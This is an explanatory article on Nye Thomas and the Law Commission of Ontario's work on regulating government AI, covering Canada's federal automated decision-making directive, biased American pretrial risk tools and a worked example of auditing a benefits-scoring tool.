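# Nye Thomas and the Law Commission of Ontario on regulating government AI

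## Who Nye Thomas is and what the Law Commission of Ontario does

Nye Thomas is the Executive Director of the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO), the province's independent law reform agency. Thomas argues that governments should regulate their own use of artificial intelligence through laws that people can enforce, and that they should do so before AI spreads through public services. Thomas supports the aim of "trustworthy AI", the label governments give to commitments that their AI will be transparent, lawful and beneficial, but believes those commitments must be backed by binding rules.

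In an interview for Law360 Canada's *Report calls for proactive regulation to address government AI accountability gap* (2021), Thomas said that Canada could "regulate this stuff proactively" because it had not developed AI technologies extensively and had seen their good and bad results elsewhere.

### From legal aid to law reform

According to the Law Commission of Ontario's *The People Behind the LCO* (2025), Thomas was previously Director General, Policy at Legal Aid Ontario, which pays for lawyers for people who cannot afford one. Thomas's work there included widening financial eligibility for legal aid and reforming the tariff, the fees lawyers earn on legal aid cases. Thomas was also responsible for the agency's strategies for Aboriginal peoples, people with mental illness and addictions, and victims of domestic violence, according to the commission's *Nye Thomas officially takes the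 helm on December 15*.

From 2004 to 2007, Thomas oversaw policy and research for the Ipperwash Inquiry, a public inquiry into policing and Indigenous protest (Law Commission of Ontario, 2015). The inquiry examined the death of Dudley George, a protester whom a provincial police officer shot in 1995. Thomas joined the LCO in October 2015 and became Executive Director that December.

This history probably explains some of Thomas's emphasis. A person who loses a benefit or stays in jail because of a computer's score is quite likely to be a legal aid client, and the lawyer who takes the case has to find out how the score was produced. Thomas still works on access to justice outside the LCO, as a member of the National Action Committee on Access to Justice and the Law Society of Ontario's Access to Innovation Committee. Thomas also sits on the strategic advisory committee of Ontario's Information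 and Privacy Commissioner, a role closer to the AI work.

### An agency that can only recommend

A law reform commission studies a part of the law, consults the people it affects and recommends changes to whoever can make them. It does not pass laws or decide cases. A Conservative provincial government abolished Ontario's earlier commission in 1995. The province set up the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) in late 2006, though the LCO gives 2008 as its founding date. According to the blog post *Ontario Creates Law Reform Commission* (December 2006), much of the money was to come from outside government to make the new body less vulnerable to political change. The risk was real, as the federal government had cut all its funding for the Law Commission of Canada that September.

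The Ministry of the Attorney General was among the first partners of the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO), and an older LCO page lists the government as one of five funders. The current list, in the LCO's *How We Make Change Happen*, includes the Law Foundation of Ontario, the Law Society of Ontario (which regulates the province's lawyers) and Osgoode Hall Law School at York University in Toronto, where the LCO has its offices, but no ministry. A Board of Governors guides the LCO's work. Its members have included deputy attorneys general, law deans and Court of Appeal judges, and some represent a funder. *Law Commission of Ontario adds Ramani Nadarajah to board of governors* (Carolino, 2026) reports the latest such appointment, an environmental law specialist who represents the Law Foundation.

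The government does not set the LCO's agenda and cannot require it to study a question. Any person or organisation in Ontario may propose a project (Lauriault, 2025, *Law commission seeks proposals for new law reform projects*). Governments may propose one too (Lakehead University, *LCO’s Call for Proposals*), and the LCO then chooses from the proposals that fit its mandate and selection criteria.

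A Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) project usually starts with an issue paper that lays out the problem and the choices, followed by consultation and a final report with recommendations. For its AI work, the LCO held four workshops with Ontario's digital service, published an issue paper in 2021 and published a final report in 2022. It also drew on an advisory committee that included lawyers from the federal Department of Justice and the Ontario Human Rights Commission, and Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist from New York University.

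After the LCO publishes a final report, it can only try to persuade governments to adopt its recommendations, and it treats the extent to which they do so as at least one measure of its success. Articles, interviews and submissions to legislators are therefore part of its law reform work, and much of what Thomas has said about AI comes from them. In its plan for 2026 to 2028, the LCO lists both public education and law reform among its priorities and promises short, timely projects on changing technologies, according to Law Times' *Ontario Law Commission to concentrate on law reform, public education*.

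### Who did the AI work

Thomas directs all of the AI work and has written, co-written or series-edited some of its texts. Two staff lawyers lead the projects. Susie Lindsay, a former litigator and a research fellow at Harvard's centre for internet and society, joined in 2018 and leads the project on AI regulation and human rights, which covers civil and administrative justice. Ryan Fritsch, who joined in 2016 and had also worked at Legal Aid Ontario, leads the project on criminal justice. The criminal justice project ended with the Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), which makes 29 recommendations (So, *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice*, 2026). Fritsch, not Thomas, presented it to a general audience on a legal education podcast (Law Syrup, *AI in Criminal Justice (with Ryan Fritsch)*, 2026).

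| Date | Publication | Type | Issued by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Report on American criminal justice algorithms | Report | LCO |
| April 2021 | *Regulating AI: Critical Issues and Choices* | Issue paper | LCO |
| 2021 | *Comparing European and Canadian AI Regulation* | Report | LCO with a University of Ottawa research chair |
| June 2022 | *Accountable AI* | Final report | LCO |
| March 2024 | *Regulating AI: Issues and Choices* | Article | Nye Thomas |
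| 2024 | Submission on Bill 194, Ontario's public sector AI bill | Submission | LCO |
| November 2024 | AI human rights impact assessment | Assessment tool | LCO and Ontario Human Rights Commission |
| March 2025 | Backgrounder to the assessment | Backgrounder | LCO |
| October 2026 | *AI in Criminal Justice* | Final report | LCO |

The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) names a person as author of only one publication on its project page for civil and administrative justice, the 2024 article by Thomas. The LCO's name on a report does not show who drafted which part. Recommendations in those reports are the commission's positions, not personal statements by Thomas, even though he is its director.

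### What a government owes that a company does not

The LCO concentrates on government AI partly because governments have greater legal obligations than businesses. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the country's constitutional bill of rights, binds governments but not private businesses. If a shop's software wrongly flags a customer as a thief, the customer may have a claim under privacy or human rights law, but not under the Charter. If police software makes the same mistake and officers act on it, the rights to liberty, equality and freedom from unreasonable search may all be at issue, and a court can exclude evidence or strike down a statute.

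Human rights codes apply more broadly. They forbid discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and disability by private employers, landlords and service providers as well as by public bodies, so the public and private sectors face fairly similar rules on bias.

They also differ on procedural fairness, the legal duty to give people affected by an official decision notice, reasons and a chance to respond. The law requires more fairness when a decision matters more to someone's rights and interests. Software makes this duty harder to meet, because an official who relies on a score may be unable to explain it. Thomas called this the "black box problem" in 2021 and linked it to disclosure, because a person who cannot learn how a system works will struggle to challenge its output.

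Canada's division of powers determines who can regulate government AI. The federal Parliament makes the criminal law and governs federal departments, which handle matters such as immigration. The provinces run most courts and hospitals, social assistance and child protection, and they set the law for municipalities and local police. The two levels overlap in areas such as bail, where Parliament writes the rules on release before trial, but in Ontario mainly provincial prosecutors and local police apply them. Ontario can therefore legislate on how its agencies use AI, but it cannot amend the Criminal Code.

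### The federal directive, step by step

The federal government acted first. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect on April 1, 2019, with compliance required a year later, according to AGORA's archived copy, *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*. Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make, or help officials make, decisions about people, whether or not the software learns from data. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued the directive under the Financial Administration Act. It amended the directive in April 2023, after a third review announced to departments in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, and again in June 2025.

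A department first has to work out whether the directive covers its system. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, sets five conditions:

- A federal department uses the system.
- The department developed or bought it after April 1, 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
- The system contributes to an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect legal rights, privileges or interests.
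- It replaces or assists human judgment.
- It is in live use, which includes pilots that affect real clients.

The directive applies broadly, covering even a tool that only summarises a file for the officer who decides, or a simple set of rules that replaces an official's discretion. It does not cover a check that an applicant is 18 where a regulation clearly fixes that age. About 97 institutions must comply. The Canadian Armed Forces and the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays child benefits as well as collecting tax, are exempt. National security systems are also exempt, though the government asks departments to follow as many of the requirements as secrecy allows.

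The next step is an AI impact assessment, a structured review of a system's purpose, data, risks and remedies. The department fills in a questionnaire itself at the start of design and again before launch, then publishes the final result. It must update the answers on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The October 2025 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points takes 15% off its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels.

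The deduction can change a system's level. A system with 90 risk points scores about 53%, which puts it in Level III. If it also has 60 safeguard points, its score drops to 76.5, or about 45%, which puts it in Level II. The instructions also say that an official who does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it makes the system look safer than anyone knows it to be.

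The level then decides how much the department has to do. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in the 2023 text, scales the main duties like this:

| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide alone | None |
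| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must decide | Head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

So if the hypothetical system above dropped one level, it would lose both its human decision-maker and the department head's sign-off. A department can also satisfy the review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

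Other duties apply at every level. The department must consult its lawyers from the concept stage and, before launch, set up tests of its data and model for unintended bias. If it uses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to inspect and test it. Once the system is running, the department must monitor outcomes, tell people how they can challenge a decision, and publish information on how well the system meets its goals. From Level II upward, it must also tell people in plain language that an automated system will play a part in the decision. At the higher levels, when it refuses someone a benefit, it must include an explanation with the refusal.

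The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft that preceded the 2025 revision, proposed that departments also test for accuracy and human rights infringements, and that they record complaints and every time a human overrode the system. It dropped an existing duty to release government-owned source code.

The directive's weak point is enforcement. If a department ignores it, the Treasury Board may impose any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows, which keeps the matter inside government. A person affected by a decision has to challenge the decision itself, for instance by asking a court to find it procedurally unfair. Lawyers distinguish hard law, binding rules such as statutes and regulations, from soft law, the guidelines, principles and best practices that courts can't enforce. The directive binds civil servants,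 but for citizens it is close to soft law. In 2021 the LCO recommended legislation or regulations instead, because they set a higher legal standard and go through public scrutiny. Thomas still thought the directive was a good model to build on.

Thomas's main complaint in that interview was that the directive does not apply to AI tools in criminal justice, where the effect on rights could be "extraordinary". The directive covers federal departments, which do not include the courts, Ontario's prosecutors or Toronto's police. A tool that scored accused people for bail hearings in Toronto could therefore go into use without any of the steps above.

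## 2020: What American criminal justice algorithms taught

American courts had used such tools for years. A pretrial risk assessment scores an accused person's chance of missing court or being arrested again, and judges consult the score when deciding whether to release the person before trial. The Law Commission of Ontario's *The Rise and Fall of Algorithms in American Criminal Justice* (2020) is about how these tools spread and why many of their supporters gave up on them. The LCO published it in October as the first of its issue papers on AI.

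The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) had little to study in Canada. *Harnessing the Power of AI Technology*, a commentary on the report by the legal scholars Silver and Christian, noted that Canadians learned of government algorithms only through lawsuits, access to information requests and news stories. According to the LCO's project page, pretrial tools in the United States were probably the most widely used algorithms in criminal proceedings anywhere, and their growth had prompted an unusually rapid evaluation of how they worked. Thomas told a legal symposium in 2019 that the tools were used in places with more than a quarter of the American population, according to Law Times' *‘Ethical’ artificial intelligence no silver bullet to due process issues, says panel*.

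### From money bail to risk scores

Many American courts release an accused person only in return for money, which the person loses if they don't come back. Under money bail, someone with savings can go home while someone without them waits in jail, whatever danger either one poses. Reformers wanted judges to look at risk instead. Green (2020) cites a 2017 bill by Senators Kamala Harris, a Democrat, and Rand Paul, a Republican, that proposed replacing money bail with risk assessments so that more people would go free before trial.

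Reformers also hoped to reduce racism. Thomas told Law Times in 2020, for *AI use in U.S. criminal justice reinforced racialized decision-making*, that the tools' promoters wanted to limit the subjective judgments by police, prosecutors and judges that had penalised African Americans more heavily than whites. He said they were not seeking harsher justice or lower costs.

The tools lost much of this support within a few years. *AI and the Assessment of Risk in Bail, Sentencing and Recidivism* (D'Andrea and Christian, 2025), a paper for the LCO, recounts a study by the newsroom ProPublica of COMPAS, a commercial tool that draws on more than 100 personal details. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at about twice the rate of white defendants. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted risk assessment, announced that the tools could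 "no longer be a part of our solution".

Law360's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Is Biased And Indefensible*, an opinion piece by an advocate for the bail industry, describes critics across the political spectrum who first asked for transparency and later for an end to the tools. The industry had an interest in that outcome, because it loses business when courts stop requiring money bail. But the privacy group EPIC reported that even an organisation funded by the creators of a widely used tool had conceded that assessments alone could not deliver pretrial justice.

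### From arrest records to a judge's decision

A developer starts with records of people whom courts released and looks for facts that correlated with missed court dates or new arrests. The Public Safety Assessment, a common American tool, uses facts such as age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, and earlier convictions. Other tools add factors that a person can change, such as unemployment or drug use. The developer gives each factor a weight, and the software combines the weighted factors into a score. Thomas's symposium audience saw this process in the Law Commission of Ontario's *Access to Justice Week Data and Design Symposium* (2019) slides.

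Someone then divides the scores into bands, usually low, medium and high. A table called a release matrix pairs each band with a recommendation, such as release, a curfew or detention. The judge sees the result and decides.

Bias enters the tool through the records it uses. Most crimes never reach the police, so arrest data partly reflect where the police were looking. If police stop Black people more often, Black people will build up more arrests for the same conduct, and the tool will rate them as riskier. Removing race from the factors does not solve this, because earlier arrests and convictions carry much of the same information. The outcome the tool predicts, a new arrest, is biased in the same way.

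Secrecy mostly concerns the weights, which many vendors treat as trade secrets. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court upheld a six-year sentence although the judge had relied on a COMPAS score and the defendant could not find out how the software produced it. Paul Zilly, also in Wisconsin, had agreed to a plea deal of 12 months for stealing a lawn mower, but the judge saw a high COMPAS score and imposed 24. After a challenge, the sentence was reduced to 18 months, which the judge said would probably have been the sentence without the score. The creator of COMPAS testified that it was never meant for sentencing. Both cases concern sentencing, but a person at a bail hearing faces the same difficulty and has less time to deal with it.

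Whoever sets the risk bands has to decide how much risk is too much. The LCO called that "an explicit policy choice" in its executive summary, which *Artificial Intelligence and Law Reform*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, quotes at length. Some American courts treat a high score as a reason for detention, while others release a person with the same score and arrange housing, income support and a social worker. A threshold that works in one city can fail in another, so the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* calls for checks against local data and regular evaluation by the local community.

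### Why a tool can be fair and unfair at once

Even a tool with open weights and good data can treat two groups differently. The table gives an example with invented numbers. The example assumes that the court releases everyone, because nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have been arrested again if released.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
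| People with a new arrest | 500 | 200 |
| People the tool flags as high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 140 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 60 |
| People with no new arrest | 500 | 800 |

In each group, 70% of the people the tool flags have a new arrest (350 of 500 and 140 of 200), and the tool flags 70% of the people who have a new arrest. A vendor could truthfully say that it works equally well for both groups. But it wrongly flags 30% of the people with no new arrest in the first group (150 of 500) and only 7.5% in the second (60 of 800), so a critic could also truthfully say that people with no new arrest are four times as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group.

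The gap arises because the groups have different arrest rates. In both groups, the tool flags as many people as have a new arrest, and 30% of its flags are wrong. The share of people without a new arrest who are wrongly flagged is therefore 0.3 times the number with a new arrest, divided by the number without one, so it rises with the arrest rate. The developer could raise the threshold for the first group to reduce its wrong flags, but the tool would then miss more of that group's new arrests.

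The LCO listed these "metrics of fairness" among its ten issues for Canada because the choice of metric can determine whether a tool counts as discriminatory. Biased policing makes the problem worse. If police watch the first group more closely, some of the difference between 500 and 200 comes from that closer policing rather than from a difference in conduct. The tool would still pass its accuracy test, because the test uses the same arrests.

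### The LCO's lessons for Canada

The LCO warned against adopting "unproven and under-evaluated technologies too quickly" to deal with old and complex problems, but it did not conclude that Canada should keep algorithms out of its criminal courts. It wanted governments to close gaps in the law before they used such tools, and it thought court cases could not close those gaps. Few accused people can afford to investigate a whole system, and as the Slaw column pointed out, people who benefit from a score have no reason to challenge it.

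In the 2020 interview, Thomas stressed that if Canada adopted these tools, a wide range of people would have to help develop them, not just a few developers working behind closed doors. A developer can calculate how many people a threshold will wrongly flag, but has no special authority to say how many are acceptable. Defence lawyers and people from heavily policed neighbourhoods may also see problems in arrest data that an engineer would miss. In *Regulating AI*, Thomas, Chochla and Lindsay (2021) repeated the call for broad participation, especially by the communities that the technology would affect most. Thomas did not explain who should decide when participants disagree, as they probably would over the threshold for detention, for example.

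Thomas also told Law Times that American courts had introduced the tools without adequate ways for people to understand, challenge or appeal a recommendation, so the predictions were "very, very difficult to challenge".

Silver and Christian praised the report but thought it skipped a more basic question, whether courts should use these tools at all. Inviting the public to help design a tool assumes that there will be one. Transparency does not free someone jailed because of a high score, even if it lets them find out why the system gave it.

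I think the criticism needs some qualification.

Thomas had told Law Times that Canadians should ask "if they should do it at all", and the LCO's closing questions include whether to impose a moratorium. But the LCO left that question open while setting out in some detail how to govern the tools, and it expected Canadian policymakers to consider them sooner or later. A reader could easily conclude that adoption was likely. Christian later co-wrote the LCO's 2025 paper, which has a section called "To use or not to use?" Thomas was one of the series editors, but the paper's views are not necessarily the LCO's.

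### Are judges better without scores?

Judges without scores are also biased and inconsistent, as the LCO accepted. Nairobi Law Monthly's *Understanding Risk Assessment Instruments in Criminal Justice* describes a study by Jung and colleagues of one American jurisdiction, where the share of people whom judges released ranged from about 50% to almost 90%. In the researchers' simulation, following a checklist with only two factors, age and earlier missed court dates, would have reduced the number of people detained by 30% with no corresponding rise in misconduct. Anyone could check such a short list by hand, which would largely solve the problem of secrecy. But the simulation assumed that the checklist was always followed, and real judges can ignore it.

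Research on accuracy also favours the tools. Desmarais and colleagues cite decades of studies in which statistical predictions beat unaided human judgment. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Tools* (2023) reaches the same conclusion, based partly on a 1996 analysis of 136 studies. D'Andrea and Christian cite a January 2018 study that found algorithms no more accurate than people, but Desmarais and colleagues point to two studies from 2020 that support the older finding. The tools probably predict arrests better than judges do, but that does not answer the complaint that arrests are a poor measure of crime.

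Judges also use the scores selectively. TechYes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024) reports on a study by Esthappan in which many judges relied on their own moral views about particular charges to decide when a score was legitimate. A score can therefore make a judge's existing preferences look more scientific without changing them. Some judges in the study used scores to save time, since hearings often last less than five minutes.

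Some American reforms that used these tools cut detention, but where a state also limits money bail, it is hard to tell how much of the fall comes from the tool. Robinson and Koepke's *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019) found it unclear whether the tools typically cause "substantial and lasting reduction in jailing". The Center for Justice Innovation's *Beyond the Algorithm*, which had support from the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures, was more hopeful and argued that courts without such tools often fail to reduce unnecessary detention. The centre's later *Minding Machines* (2024) wrote of the tools' "erstwhile promise", which bad data had undermined.

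A court could use the tools only to release people. The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* suggests that using them to speed up release might be reasonable, but that they should never be used to detain anyone without an individual hearing. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights takes a similar position. In the example above, the 150 people wrongly flagged in the first group would then get a hearing instead of being detained without one. They would still wait longer than others, and a judge who knew about the flag might hold it against them.

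According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *AI Taxonomy* (2026), comprehensive data on how many American agencies use AI remain limited, and promotion of its benefits has outpaced shared standards for evaluating it.

### Does the American evidence apply to Canada?

Thomas pointed out in 2019 that Canada does not have money bail. This weakens the case for the tools more than the case against them, because their main appeal in the United States was as a way to free people jailed for lack of money.

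Canada has its own evidence. In *Ewert v. Canada*, the Supreme Court of Canada recognised that using risk tools across cultures could produce cultural bias. The Ontario Bar Association's *Law Commission of Ontario* (2025), a response to the 2025 paper, cites a 2022 Alberta appeal decision on factors such as steady work and family support. The judges warned that these factors look neutral but count against Indigenous people, who disproportionately lack them because of discrimination. In a 2019 case, an Ontario court heard evidence that the province's own risk tool did not account for the background circumstances that judges must consider when they sentence Indigenous people. The association concluded that algorithmic risk assessments are incompatible with the law on sentencing Indigenous and Black offenders.

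These cases complicate the claim that Canada still has time to prepare. Thomas said in 2020 that AI was not yet in operation in Canadian criminal justice, and D'Andrea and Christian said the same of AI risk tools in 2025. But Canadian prisons and courts have used statistical risk scores for years, and these raise the same problems of bias and disclosure whether or not they are called AI. *Demystifying AI in Criminal Justice* (2025) notes that people can now relabel such older tools as AI.

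Canadian courts do seem less tolerant of secrecy. In *May v. Ferndale Institution* (2005), the Supreme Court held that prisoners were entitled to the scoring matrix behind a computerised security rating. Silver and Christian read the case as confirming a right to see proprietary software. The 2025 paper is more careful, because the prison service does not seem to have withheld the matrix to protect a trade secret. The paper still predicts that Charter rights will prevail over a company's commercial interests, which is reasonable, but the court did not have to decide that question.

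D'Andrea and Christian also suggest that courts treat risk scores as expert evidence, so that a prosecutor would have to prove a tool reliable before using it. A Saskatchewan judge took this approach in 2006, when a tool put an offender's chance of reoffending within two years at 70% and a human expert put it at 52%. The judge gave the tool's result no weight because the prosecution had not shown that the tool was reliable.

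This protection would probably be weaker at a bail hearing, where evidence only has to be credible and trustworthy, according to parliamentary committee testimony on openparliament.ca. Defence lawyers often argue bail on serious charges with only a short police summary of the case. If a risk score came with the summary, the accused could go ahead without knowing how the software had produced the score, or stay in jail while a lawyer tried to find out.

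## 2021 to early 2024: Why principles for trustworthy AI need enforceable law

Software can score a welfare claim without anyone being able to tell the applicant how, a problem that an accused person can also face at a bail hearing. In April 2021, the LCO turned from criminal courts to government decisions in general with *Regulating AI: Critical Issues and Choices*, which Thomas wrote with Susie Lindsay and Erin Chochla, then a student scholar at the LCO. They wanted Canadian governments to legislate before coming to depend on AI.

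### The case for acting early

Other governments had already tried these tools. Thomas and colleagues cited a study that found 45% of 142 American federal departments and agencies had experimented with AI, and they listed uses abroad, from ranking housing applicants to predicting child abuse. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Accountable AI* (2022), whose principal author was Lindsay, describes three systems used in social benefits: Robodebt in Australia, MiDAS in Michigan and SyRI in the Netherlands. Each searched government records for irregularities and was reformed or cancelled after legal challenges. The LCO valued the Australian class action at US$1.7 billion.

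Thomas thought Canada still had time to learn from these failures. In *The train is coming*, a *Canadian Lawyer* interview after the 2021 report, Thomas said public sector interest was "exploding", while provinces, municipalities and tribunals were not equipped to deal with bias, secrecy or remedies.

The claim that Canada used little AI was the weakest part of the argument. Thomas also told Law360 Canada that, without mandatory disclosure, nobody knew who was developing these systems or why. If so, nobody could be sure there were few of them. According to the 2021 report, police in Toronto, Calgary, Edmonton and Ottawa, and five more regional forces in Ontario, already used facial recognition. Rules for policing were therefore late, which strengthens the case for a public list of systems but also means Canada had less of a head start.

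### Why principles are not enough

Most governments had begun with principles. By April 2020 the German group AlgorithmWatch had counted more than 160 sets of AI guidelines, at least six of them Canadian. One of the most detailed came from a European Commission expert group. It set seven requirements, including transparency and accountability, and came with a checklist that organisations could use "as they see fit".

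Thomas and colleagues thought such guidelines were too vague and relied too much on voluntary compliance. A guideline may call for a system to be lawful without specifying which laws apply. If an agency ignores it, there is usually no penalty and no remedy for the person harmed. Critics call this "ethics washing" because an organisation can advertise its ethics without changing what it does.

The lack of a remedy is the strongest of these objections. A law requiring AI to be "fair" would also be vague, because it would not tell an official which measure of fairness to use, but a court could interpret it and order a ministry to obey it. If a ministry only promises fairness and then stops someone's payments because of a wrong score, that person needs some other legal ground to challenge the decision, as they would under the federal directive.

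Thomas was more reserved when writing alone. In his March 2024 article, he attributed these criticisms to unnamed critics and presented the need for legislation as the LCO's view.

### Ontario's three commitments

In May 2021 Ontario opened a consultation on its own Trustworthy AI Framework, which had three commitments: "No AI in secret", AI use that Ontarians can trust, and AI that serves all Ontarians. In September it promised to put its draft principles into practice and improve its public inventory of algorithms. It issued revised principles in January 2022.

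The LCO made a submission on the framework in 2021. Law360 Canada's *Law commission makes recommendations for Ontario’s proper handling of AI* reported that the LCO had called on the province to legislate, provide direction and involve the public.

The first commitment shows what legislation could add. In March 2021 Ontario's online catalogue described eight tools, including a COVID-19 questionnaire for people entering courthouses. An outsider could not tell whether other ministries had no AI or had not listed it. A legal duty to list every system would make omissions unlawful, though it would not guarantee a complete list.

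*Accountable AI* followed with 19 recommendations. Nine concern the framework, which the LCO wanted the province to put into legislation and extend to municipalities, agencies, courts and tribunals. The LCO also wanted the province to write a separate framework for criminal justice and to delay high-risk systems until it had adopted the main one. Two recommendations cover the content of the law, one is for a provincial human rights strategy on AI, and two deal with administrative law, including an Ontario version of the federal directive. The last five mostly concern court procedure, evidence and training, though one is that the province not use a 2019 statute to block negligence claims over its AI.

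The Law Commission of Ontario also presented its AI work to the International Legal Aid Group at Harvard Law School in 2023 and to an access to justice forum at Osgoode in 2024. The commission does not name the speaker at either event.

### The choices in Thomas's 2024 article

By March 2024, when Thomas published *Regulating AI: Issues and Choices*, the debate in many places had moved from whether to regulate AI to how. Thomas discussed the choice between ethical guidelines and hard law, along with four other issues.

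One question was whether to pass a broad national statute or narrower laws. The European Union's AI Act runs to more than 100 pages and covers both governments and companies. A law that broad leaves few gaps, but its general rules may not suit a setting such as policing. American states and cities had mostly written narrow laws. New York City regulated hiring software, for example, and more than 20 jurisdictions banned or restricted facial recognition by police. The United Kingdom had no AI statute and gave its existing regulators five principles to apply.

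Canada's federal government had proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a bill of about ten pages that left most details to later regulations. Thomas called it an important advance, but it did not apply to most government systems. Because Canada divides powers between the federal and provincial governments, even a better federal law would have needed provincial laws as well.

AIDA never became law. It was part of a larger 2022 bill that died, along with all other unfinished government bills, when the government ended the session by proroguing Parliament in January 2025. Lindsay and Thomas (2025) still discussed it in *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment Backgrounder* as a sign of how the federal government viewed AI legislation.

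Thomas also discussed regulation by risk, which places heavier duties on more dangerous systems. Thomas counted two levels of risk in AIDA and three in the European law; the federal directive has four. The 2021 report had already rejected two-level schemes. If a system just below "high risk" escapes most duties, an agency has a strong incentive to rate its system just below that level. With more levels, duties increase in smaller steps, but the agency may still understate the risk, so Thomas and colleagues wanted governments to publish their risk assessments.

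Thomas found wide agreement that governments should disclose something, but large differences over how much, when and to whom. Enforcement also varied. AIDA would have created a commissioner to enforce it but, unlike some American statutes, would not have given people harmed by a system a dedicated right to sue.

### What the smart mix keeps of soft law

The LCO proposes a "smart mix", in which a statute sets binding minimum requirements, and guidelines and directives add to them. The 2021 report sketches three layers. General legislation would define AI and require disclosure, impact assessments, audits and remedies. Rules for particular ministries, courts or agencies would set out how each may use its tools. Standards and best practices would cover technical matters such as data quality and procurement, with priority for standards that prevent discrimination caused by biased data.

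Soft law is therefore still the better place for details. A legislature can require a ministry to test for bias, but fixing the statistical test in a statute would be unwise. Lindsay and Thomas were wary of writing the details of any assessment tool, including the LCO's own, into law. They wanted statutes to require a human rights assessment and leave its form to standards and directives. They would accept a requirement in regulations as second best.

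### A benefits tool under the LCO's rules

Suppose an Ontario ministry buys software that scores each application for social assistance from 0 to 100 on how likely the applicant is to have misstated their income. Applications that score above 70 go to an investigator, which delays payment by three weeks. An official makes every final decision.

Thomas and colleagues wanted the legal definition to include tools that only produce scores, because some of the most controversial systems work that way. They anticipated that a vendor might say such software only gives information and decides nothing.

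The ministry would then have to meet the baseline duties, which apply to every system regardless of risk. The 2021 report's examples of these duties, such as testing for bias before launch, come from those the federal directive imposes at every level. These duties give some protection even if the ministry wrongly rates its tool as low risk.

The next step is the AI register, a public list of the systems a government uses. For a tool with this much effect on people, the LCO would want the entry to describe the training data, the factors and their weights, the thresholds and the test results. A legal aid lawyer could then learn that irregular bank deposits raise an applicant's score. Someone planning fraud could learn this too, and many officials told the LCO they worried about such "gaming". The ministry could perhaps publish the factors and error rates but show the exact weights only to an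 auditor.

### What the impact assessment asks

The ministry would also have to complete an impact assessment. The Law Commission of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment* (2024) is a voluntary guide to assessing bias and discrimination only. It has 26 questions about a system's purpose and effects, and 33 about reducing harm. An organisation should go through them when it first explores the idea for a system, before release, within 90 days of any material change, and every year.

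The ministry first answers questions about what the system is for, who could be harmed and whether something other than AI would work. It must then say whether the tool influences decisions and whether the tool operates in an area such as government services. It answers yes to both, so the tool may be high risk and the ministry must continue.

The next questions are about differences in treatment. The ministry has to find out whom the tool flags and whether any factor is a proxy for a characteristic protected by human rights law. The guide's examples are postal codes, which can reveal race, and gaps in work history, which are more common among women. In this case, the ministry finds that irregular deposits often come from late child support, so the tool flags many lone parents, whose family status is a protected characteristic in Ontario.

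Three questions then test whether the difference is permissible. Does the tool exist to help a disadvantaged group? Does being flagged harm people? Is there a justifiable reason for the difference? Suppose the answers are no, yes and no.

The 2024 guide has a mistake here. It sorts systems into six categories and advises organisations to consider limiting or abandoning a system because of unjustified discrimination only if it falls in the sixth. The ministry's tool falls there only if the ministry answers no to all three questions. A yes to any of them puts the tool in the fifth category, for systems that qualify for an exception, so the guide, read literally, excuses the tool because it harms people.

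A human rights lawyer would probably notice the mistake, but the LCO also wanted the guide to help people without that training. The LCO and the Ontario Human Rights Commission are revising the guide after consultations and legal changes. The mistake supports Lindsay and Thomas's view that such details do not belong in a statute, since the two commissions can correct a guide without waiting for the legislature. It also supports their call for outside review of high-risk systems, because a ministry that assesses itself could accept the lenient result.

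Some companies wanted the guide to provide a pass or licence they could rely on if someone challenged their system. The LCO refused because an assessment before launch cannot show that a system will never discriminate once it is running.

### Audit, remedy and oversight

An audit checks what the system does in practice. The guide asks whether an independent third party carried it out, which measure of fairness the organisation used and why. After a year, an auditor of the invented tool might find this:

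| | Lone parents | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Flagged by the tool | 400 | 600 |
| Misstated income confirmed | 100 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 300 | 360 |

The tool flags 20% of lone parents and 7.5% of other applicants. Its flags are also wrong more often for lone parents (75%) than for others (60%). The auditor could rerun the scores without the deposits factor to see how much of the gap disappears. The auditor should also check a random sample of unflagged applications to estimate how many misstatements the tool misses.

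A wrongly flagged parent needs a remedy quickly. Thomas and colleagues preferred the approach in a proposed Washington State law, which would let people appeal a decision that software made or informed, suspend the decision at once if it affected a legal right, and allow a human to reverse it. Someone injured by a serious breach could also sue to get a lost benefit back.

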